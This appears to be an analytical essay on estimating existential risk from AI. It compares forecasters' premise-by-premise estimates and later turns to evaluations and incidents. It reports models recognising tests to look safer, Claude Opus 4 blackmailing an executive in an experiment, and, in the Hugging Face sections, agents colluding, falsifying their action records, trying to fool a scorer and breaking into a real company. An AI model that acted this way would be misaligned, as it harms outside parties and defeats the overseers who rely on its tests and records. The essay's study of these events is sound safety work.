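Waiting until 2070 wouldn't do much to test the estimates either. If humanity got there safely, the result would hardly favour one estimate over the other, because someone who had put the risk at 0.5% would have given that outcome a 99.5% chance, and Carlsmith in 2021 would have given it 95%. This is at least one point in favour of FRI's skeptics, who distrusted arguments with many steps.

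### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers' estimates are public. They range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Two very low estimates account for most of this spread, but without them the highest is still nearly 200 times the lowest. The table compares five reviewers' probabilities for each premise with Carlsmith's.

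| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Joe Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
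| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Wallace and the software engineer both put P(doom) at 2%, and that figure alone would not have shown that they disagreed about almost everything. Wallace, a philosopher, doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, but thought disaster very likely if companies did build them and they proved hard to align. The engineer was nearly sure that people could build them, but expected warnings and corrections to prevent serious damage. If APS systems arrived in 2035, Wallace would have to raise his estimate a lot, while the engineer's would barely change.

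Splitting the argument into premises also helps to locate the larger disagreements, even if the total is unreliable. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 400, and premise 5 for a factor of 80. Thorstad was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that people could build APS systems at all.

In Kokotajlo's row, the six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. The reviewers didn't have to calculate their overall estimates from the premises, and he was one of those who suspected that multiplying many probabilities gives answers that are too low.

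The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that has long warned about AI. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with three premises: people can build APS systems, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was probably too low. Most of his hope came from the possibility that advanced AI would take longer than he expected.

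### Does doom or survival need more things to happen?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
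- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has such goals.

Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and the period is a few thousand years. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% each, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and at 10% each, it is one in ten thousand.

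The most pessimistic of these calculations makes destruction 6,561 times as likely as the most optimistic. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival, but the chances of survival are 34% and 99.99%, a ratio of about three. The disagreement therefore looks much larger when people compare the chances of destruction than when they compare the chances of survival.

They hope their approach will shift the burden of proof. Someone who dismisses stories of doom as speculative has to say which survival story she is relying on, and that may be speculative too. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that science or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI, she must also think there is a 75% chance that the systems' goals or oversight would save us if it were built, for the risk to be as low as 5%.

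This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't establish 5% as a reasonable minimum. The 6% result depends on there being exactly four stories, although even odds for each may feel like a neutral starting point. Cappelen and colleagues allow that there could be others, and two more at even odds would reduce the risk to 1.6%. Counting the last two of the original four as one, also at even odds, would give 12.5%.

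The survival stories are also more like Carlsmith's argument than they seem, because in both, several things must go wrong before humanity is lost. Carlsmith restated his six premises as six chances to avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives the argument a disjunctive structure, in which any one of many failures could be enough for ruin. To avoid ruin, people would have to solve the technical problem of alignment and find a way of deploying advanced AI that stops somebody else's AI from destroying the world, and the organisations in charge would have to manage all this competently. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

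He doesn't give a probability for each requirement, but a hypothetical example shows how much the argument's structure affects the estimate. Suppose there are six independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance of meeting them all is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the chance of ruin is 74%. Someone who thinks each requirement will probably be met can therefore still think ruin is likely. If instead any one of four independent safeguards would be enough to prevent ruin, and each has only a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6%.

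Carlsmith's structure is right when each obstacle could stop a catastrophe on its own. If nobody can build APS systems, it doesn't matter whether anybody knows how to align them. Soares's is right when avoiding a catastrophe requires several things to all succeed. Suppose twenty companies deploy powerful systems and each independently has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

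A realistic model would probably include both steps needed for catastrophe and steps needed for survival. Suppose there is a 65% chance that people can build APS systems, as Carlsmith estimates, and that survival then depends on six requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance that at least one requirement fails is 74%, so the risk is 0.65 × 74%, or 48%. Soares accepts something like this, saying that a chance of avoiding the alignment problem altogether would set a minimum for the chance of survival.

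Whether to think of the later steps as safeguards or as requirements depends largely on whether people could recover from a failure. Carlsmith thought they might. He imagined AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and people responding with product recalls, laws and treaties. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans. But MIRI argues that we would have to align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because a failure would kill everyone. Soares also doubts that a warning would make governments competent, given how the US government responded to COVID-19. These disagreements are about the world, so neither side can settle them by changing how it structures its argument.

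### Why the probabilities have to be conditional

All of these calculations go wrong if people multiply related probabilities as if they were independent. The six requirements might share a cause of success or failure, such as how competently humanity handles AI.

Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that humanity is competent, in which case it meets each requirement with a probability of 95%. Otherwise, it meets each with a probability of 50%. The chance of meeting any one requirement is still 80% overall, but the chance of meeting all six is now

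⅔ × 0.95⁶ + ⅓ × 0.5⁶ = 49% + 0.5% ≈ 50%

which is almost twice the 26% from simple multiplication. The reason is that each success is evidence of competence. After one success, the chance of the next rises from 80% to 86%, and by the sixth requirement it is 94%. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right answer.

The same mistake has the opposite effect on the survival stories. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each of four safeguards fails 20% of the time if humanity is competent and 80% of the time if it is incompetent. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail is 21%, instead of the 6% it would be if the failures were independent.

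| What humanity needs | Risk if the steps are unrelated | Risk if they share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| All six requirements, each 80% likely | 74% | 50% |
| Any one of four safeguards, each 50% likely | 6% | 21% |

Ignoring the common cause made the estimated risk too high in the first row and too low in the second. Accounting for it makes the gap between the two structures' estimates much smaller, though still large.

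Carlsmith and Cappelen et al. both ask for conditional probabilities, so their formulas are correct, but these probabilities are hard to estimate. To judge premise 5, a reader has to imagine learning that companies deployed dangerous systems, that testing didn't catch the problem and that earlier warnings weren't enough. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully take this in and may therefore give the later premises probabilities that are too low.

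Soares agrees that his requirements are related, and says that the chance of survival must therefore be higher than the product of the separate chances. Adding more requirements to his list couldn't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He remains pessimistic because he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong about that.

Safeguards can also undermine each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. In this story, successful oversight made a ban less likely, and a model that gave each safeguard a fixed probability would leave out this effect.

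### How splitting and storytelling can mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, calls one danger of multiplying many probabilities the "multiple-stage fallacy". People tend to avoid very high probabilities because such numbers seem overconfident, so each extra premise lowers the total even if it adds no real doubt. For example, someone who never assigns a probability above 80% can give a conclusion at most about 26% if she splits the argument into six premises, about 51% if she uses three, and 80% if she judges the conclusion directly.

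Carlsmith wrote his three-premise version partly to guard against this, and it gave the same 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he deliberately made the probabilities consistent between versions and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would give the long version to one group and the short version to another, and compare their overall probabilities.

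There can also be good reasons to give a premise a very high probability. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people because of any one of several advantages, such as its speed or its mathematical ability. If that is right, 95% may be reasonable for such a premise, because it would be false only if every advantage fell short. But the advantages might share a weakness. If scientific progress depends mainly on slow physical experiments, speed and mathematical ability might both help less than expected.

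The opposite mistake is to use so few premises that the argument leaves out its doubtful steps. A commenter on Soares's post complained that Soares treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, but didn't list this as a premise. Carlsmith notes more generally that some events do require many things to happen, and that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide this.

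A vivid story can also hide how unlikely a long chain of events is. In MIRI's best-known example, an AI system gets access to the internet, orders proteins from a commercial laboratory and persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter everyone's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Each detail makes the story less likely, because one more thing has to happen, but it also makes the story easier to picture and may make it feel more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

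MIRI offers the story only as an example of what a sufficiently intelligent system could do, so showing that the proteins would fail wouldn't refute the general claim. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that the story shouldn't make anyone much more confident in the claim. That confidence should depend on the combined probability of all the ways a system could win, including those nobody has thought of, and one example is weak evidence about that probability.

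Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own argument. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that he mostly discussed AI risk with people who were already concerned about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, but said this was difficult.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

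Ord and colleagues propose a more explicit way to allow for such doubts. When someone argues that a catastrophe has a certain probability, that figure holds only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report concludes that the risk from AI is 0.1%. You think there is a 90% chance that its argument is sound, and you would put the risk at 10% if it weren't. Your estimate should be

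0.1% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.1 = 0.09% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

which is eleven times the report's figure. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) isn't the chance that the report is wrong about the risk. It is what you would believe about the risk if you had to disregard the report's argument.

More than nine-tenths of the 1.1% comes from the 10%, for which the report gives no support. The table shows how different estimates change when the argument behind each has a 90% chance of being sound.

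| Stated risk | Risk if the argument is unsound | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 77% | 10% | 70% |

For Carlsmith's 5%, the correction is tiny compared with his range of 1% to 40%. Ord and colleagues say that their method matters mainly for very low estimates. For the same reason, it also lowers very high estimates. For a stated risk of 0.1%, the formula largely replaces a guess about the catastrophe with a guess about how likely it would seem without the argument, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

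The formula is more useful against extreme confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the probability of the Large Hadron Collider creating a destructive black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, since even published papers often contain errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even a tiny risk of disaster in the cases where the physicist's reasoning is wrong would make the total risk far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

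Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is far less extreme, but the same test applies. If there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw in his reasoning, he can keep his estimate only if he would still put the risk below one in 500,000 given such a flaw. He might well do so, because he thinks that extreme claims about the future should start with tiny probabilities. Someone who starts from the fate of less intelligent species would put the risk higher. We can use the formula to work out what Thorstad has to believe, but not to show that he is wrong.

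Ord and colleagues also distinguish between flaws in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculations. In particle physics the calculations are long enough that mistakes can go unnoticed. Anyone can check Carlsmith's multiplication in a minute, so the serious doubts about his argument concern the theory and the model. He told Soares he thought there was some chance that the whole approach of treating AI systems as roughly rational agents was misguided. If it is, improving the estimates for the six premises won't help much.

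A second argument that doesn't depend on the first would help. If two independent arguments both put the risk at 0.1%, and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. If the risk is again taken to be 10% when both are flawed, the corrected estimate falls from 1.1% with one argument to about 0.2% with two. But if both arguments assume that people will notice dangerous behaviour in time, they could fail together, and the second would add much less reassurance.

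## What tests and incidents with present systems can show

Developers test each new AI model extensively, and some models have done real damage. Evidence from these tests and incidents might settle questions that arguments can't. But present systems almost certainly can't cause an existential catastrophe on their own, so using this evidence to estimate the risk requires further assumptions. Two people who make different assumptions can reasonably keep very different estimates after seeing the same result.

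### Ability, tendency and successors

A test may show that a system can do something, or that it tends to do it without being asked. It may also give some reason to think that a more capable successor would do it. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, an evaluator tells it to break in and gives it every help. To test whether it tends to, the evaluator gives it a different job and watches whether it breaks in anyway. Researchers can't test a successor that doesn't exist yet, so they have to extrapolate from a series of models or from what they know about how training produced the behaviour.

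| What the result suggests | What else must be true for it to point to existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The system can break in | The system, or somebody using it, would use such abilities in a catastrophic way, and defences would fail |
| It tends to break in unasked | It would do the same outside the test and with far more at stake, and it has the abilities to cause irreversible harm |
| Its successors would too | Developers fail to train the tendency out, and people can't recover from what the successors do |

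To be dangerous, an AI system needs both the ability to undermine its supervisors and a tendency to try. Ability alone is weak evidence of danger, since most locksmiths could burgle their neighbours but don't. Tendency alone is not much stronger evidence, because a system that always fails when it tries poses little threat.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training cut the rate of these covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and further experiments indicated that this recognition made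 covert actions rarer. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models behaving better because they recognised the tests.

The study also found that a model's reasoning mentioned being in a test more often as one training run progressed, rising from 2% to 20.6% of cases. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to make the model more capable rather than safer. So developers probably can't avoid the problem by changing their safety training. The 20.6% may also understate the model's awareness, since a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

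By early 2026, models' awareness that they were being tested was getting in the way of outside assessments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published account of how it tested the model, reported that Apollo had found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests. Apollo had also found so much of this evaluation awareness that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

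Evaluation awareness weakens good results more than bad ones, because a system that recognises a test may have a reason to look safer than it is but rarely has one to look more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe system never breaks the rules while an unsafe one breaks them in 10% of tests. If the system breaks no rules in 50 tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 50% to 0.5%.

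Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe system would recognise every test and behave well in all of them. After the same 50 clean tests, the chance that the system is unsafe would still be 17%, and a million clean tests wouldn't bring it below 16.7%. A single violation would show that the system was unsafe whether or not it could recognise tests.

### Contrived settings

Real tests are harder to interpret, because even a safe system might do something alarming if the evaluator puts it in a strange enough situation. A model might also misbehave because it has recognised the test and treats the scenario as fiction.

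The best-known example is an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. In it, models controlled the email at an invented company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. A month later, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared work of this kind to studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which scientists claimed to have taught apes language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, worked without proper control conditions and read human motives into their subjects' behaviour.

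Anthropic had conceded much of this in advance. It had said that it deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and that it knew of no such case in real use. It replied that developers need to find failures like this before they happen in real use. Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was just playing along, although the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

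The experiment shows that the behaviour can occur, but gives almost no evidence of how often it would. FRI's participants seem to have viewed such demonstrations this way in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of models pursuing the sub-goals that Bostrom's thesis predicts. The median concerned participant gave this a 65% chance and the median skeptic 14%, but the answer had no informational value for the median member of either group. One participant wrote that such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate".

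### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test, but the company was real, so the episode was not merely contrived.

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that these wouldn't obscure what the models could do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already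 publicly available.

On 8 July, agents began leaving one another messages on a shared internal system that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some got access to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator control over parts of the company's infrastructure. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

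On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the OpenAI models that had breached its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced three days later that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and disclosed the link on 21 July.

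### What drove the agents

The first explanations were fairly reassuring. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the models had been looking for answers to the test and might not have regarded this as cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's report, published four weeks later, is less comforting. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. They found that many agents had recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. They concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

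Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, they had found a general method of producing the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags, so they started several large projects to deceive or tamper with it. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part, grew out of one of these projects. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags.

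The agents knew they were being tested but, unusually, this didn't make them behave better. They tried to satisfy an imagined scorer that would look at their actions, and apparently didn't consider that anyone might read their reasoning. In every case METR saw where agents considered altering their records, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a human. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that knows it is being tested will behave as they would like.

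### Misalignment or bad security?

People already worried about AI will find much in this incident to support their view. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Agents that METR calls recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer. At least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries, though METR found only small trials. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. They collected passwords, computing power and administrator rights because these were useful for passing a test, which is roughly what the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts.

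There is also a good case that the attack was an ordinary security failure. OpenAI's agents had been passing messages in the same system since May, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access. It fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A more careful company could have prevented the attack without knowing anything new about alignment.

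OpenAI accepts that the agents were misaligned, but calls the incident an outlier that needed several unlikely things to coincide: impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had given some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

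That is a large improvement, but the incident shows why it might not be enough. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven attackers instead of 700 if each agent had decided independently, but most joined after others had made progress. Seven attackers might have achieved nothing, or they might have made enough progress for others to join. OpenAI's figure is also a good test result, so it is open to the doubts that evaluation awareness raises.

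The two readings mostly explain different things. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they carried on after recognising that they shouldn't. Misalignment explains that better, although here it means a willingness to do almost anything to pass a test. There is no sign that the agents wanted to harm people or to keep power for its own sake. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of those still running decided to wait for it to come back, and one posted a polite note on the message board saying that its password no longer worked.

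The incident is close to the best possible evidence of the agents' abilities, because they broke into a working company's defended systems. It is also strong evidence of how these two models tend to behave under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about other models or conditions. METR agreed with OpenAI not to investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced it. METR also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including whether the developer's remedies would address the root causes, could take weeks or months.

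There was too much material for people to read, so METR left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case they failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that the analysing agents had sometimes lied. Any bias in the analysis may make the agents under study look better than they were, or cleverer and better organised. This is a technical obstacle, because it would remain even if OpenAI had published everything.

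The best evidence about successors comes from OpenAI's review of how it had trained the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to get at the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Agents contacted one another without permission at a roughly constant rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

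This can support either reading. A developer that knows which rewards caused a problem has a fair chance of removing them, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has seen. But OpenAI also says that persistence is crucial for solving hard problems, and that it is difficult to make sure every task can be solved as intended at the scale of its training. The next models will therefore face many of the same pressures. The behaviour also appeared in a different internal model, from the family that later produced GPT-6 Astra. On 19 July, agents running on that model gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

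### Would the skeptics count it?

In 2023, FRI's skeptics said their views would shift if, by 2030, the most advanced models were found to be able to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

The agents clearly acquired resources, using other people's passwords and taking over computing power that a stranger had rented. The evidence on deactivation is mixed. OpenAI didn't detect the attack for more than a week, but Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and the agents did little in response. METR's main findings include nothing about a model copying itself, and METR didn't set out to assess whether one could. So the incident doesn't meet the criteria, though it raises the probability that some model will meet them by 2030.

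The question was also about ability, while the most disturbing part of the incident was the agents' tendency to seek power. Another of FRI's questions fits the incident better. It asked whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after the system had shown power-seeking behaviour. The answer is probably yes, because on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model, which was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and so almost certainly cost more than $10 million. Someone could object that the agents sought access only to pass a test, but the concerned group feared that AI would seek power as a means to something else.

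The skeptics had given this only a 5% chance, and it has probably happened. By their own estimates, though, it should hardly matter to them. The median skeptic had said that a yes would mean a risk of 0.2%, compared with 0.12% after a no. For the concerned group, the figures were 30% and 17.8%. The skeptics took part under pseudonyms, and none of them seems to have said publicly whether the incident has changed their mind.

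People who don't raise their estimate of the risk after a frightening AI incident may not be stubborn. The incident is evidence that AI systems are dangerous, but it can also reduce the risk by making people more careful. One participant wrote that published demonstrations of dangerous sub-goals would just mean that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own. Even the concerned group had trouble deciding which effect was larger. FRI asked them twice about a future in which AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate of the risk was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had at least an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate for a future without those events. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

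### What a safe record would show

If a system gets through 10,000 realistic tests without a violation, and doesn't behave differently because it recognises them as tests, an evaluator can be about 95% sure that it would break the rules in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 similar situations. This is valuable evidence about that system in those situations, but much weaker evidence about a system able to overpower the people in charge of it.

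An AI system too weak to take control has little to gain by trying, whatever its aims. If it cooperates, it may share its developers' aims, or cooperation may be its best option for now. Its behaviour would be equally good in either case until it became capable enough for rebellion to succeed. Years of safe operation before that point would therefore be weak evidence of how a system would behave after it.

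Critics such as Andreessen object that this makes the case for existential risk impossible to refute. If misbehaviour confirms the danger, and good behaviour is what a patient deceiver would show, no observation could count against it. Anyone who defends the case this way is making a mistake, because if an incident would raise your estimate of the risk, its absence has to lower it, at least slightly. Someone who became more worried in July 2026 should have been prepared to lower their estimate if the month had been quiet.

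FRI's concerned participants would have lowered their estimates of the risk modestly after years without a demonstration of dangerous abilities, and a great deal after an agreed solution to alignment, so their view is falsifiable.

Nobody can safely test in advance the narrower claim that systems above the threshold will turn on people. That doesn't make it false, and the claim that such systems will remain obedient can't be safely tested either. Engineers face a similar problem when they ask whether a bridge will bear more weight than anyone has put on it, but they have a well-tested theory of how steel behaves. AI developers have no equivalent theory of their systems' aims.

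Skeptics can make their position equally hard to refute. Each new incident will have some local cause, such as an impossible task or an ignored alarm, and a skeptic who never looks past it will never find evidence of a general problem.

A better approach is to compare how likely each view made what happened. Suppose a concerned person would have given a 90% chance to an incident like the one at Hugging Face by the end of 2026 if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it isn't, since careless companies and badly designed rewards could produce one in either case. The incident is then 1.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second. That would raise an estimated chance of catastrophe from 20% to about 27%, or from 0.1% to 0.15%. Tests that models couldn't recognise as tests, or a dependable way of reading a model's aims from its internal workings, would provide stronger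 evidence for one view or the other, but researchers don't yet have either.

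## Secrecy, interests and group loyalty in the research

People who judge the risk from AI see only a non-random part of the evidence. Companies keep some of it secret, people with something to gain or lose influence what gets studied and published, and researchers mostly work with others on their own side of the debate. For example, much of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, and from three researchers to whom OpenAI gave access for six days.

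### What outsiders can see

Anyone can ask a released model questions. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can also study its internal workings. But the leading American companies usually keep their best models' weights, training data and code private, along with some test results and the models that only their own staff use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one of these internal models, so the public couldn't have tested it beforehand.

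Companies share more with outside groups they choose. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. The GPT-5 testers examined deception, hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it also received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

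All this depends on the company's consent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on which of its decisions had caused it. Outsiders may not even know whether a company has looked for a problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released v3.2 in December 2025, the model's documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company might have run tests and kept the results to itself.

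How worried should silence make an outsider? Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and a 50% chance that its developer tests it. The test detects 80% of dangerous models and never gives a false alarm, and the developer publishes only clean results. A dangerous model would then lead to silence 90% of the time, and a safe one 50% of the time. After hearing nothing, the outsider should put the chance of danger at

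(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31%

If the outsider knew that the developer had run the test, silence would mean the model was certainly dangerous. Knowing which tests a company has run can therefore be very informative, even without the results.

Some secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen, or of how to get past its safeguards, could help an attacker. Anthropic also wants to protect trade secrets, including details of its training and computing power. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company generally withholds its models' architecture even from trusted evaluators, because they may also work for other companies.

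The reasons for secrecy apply much more strongly to publication than to review by a few specialists. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so the public can get an outside opinion without seeing the dangerous details. Trade secrets are harder to handle this way. A source told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, the details of a training run might show why a model learned to cheat, but they might also show a rival how to build a better model.

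### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reports that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

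Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms OpenAI agreed with four organisations on 16 November.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
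| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Lasts four months; restricted contact with staff |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
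| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Redactions can still matter a lot, as they did in METR's November study of Anthropic.

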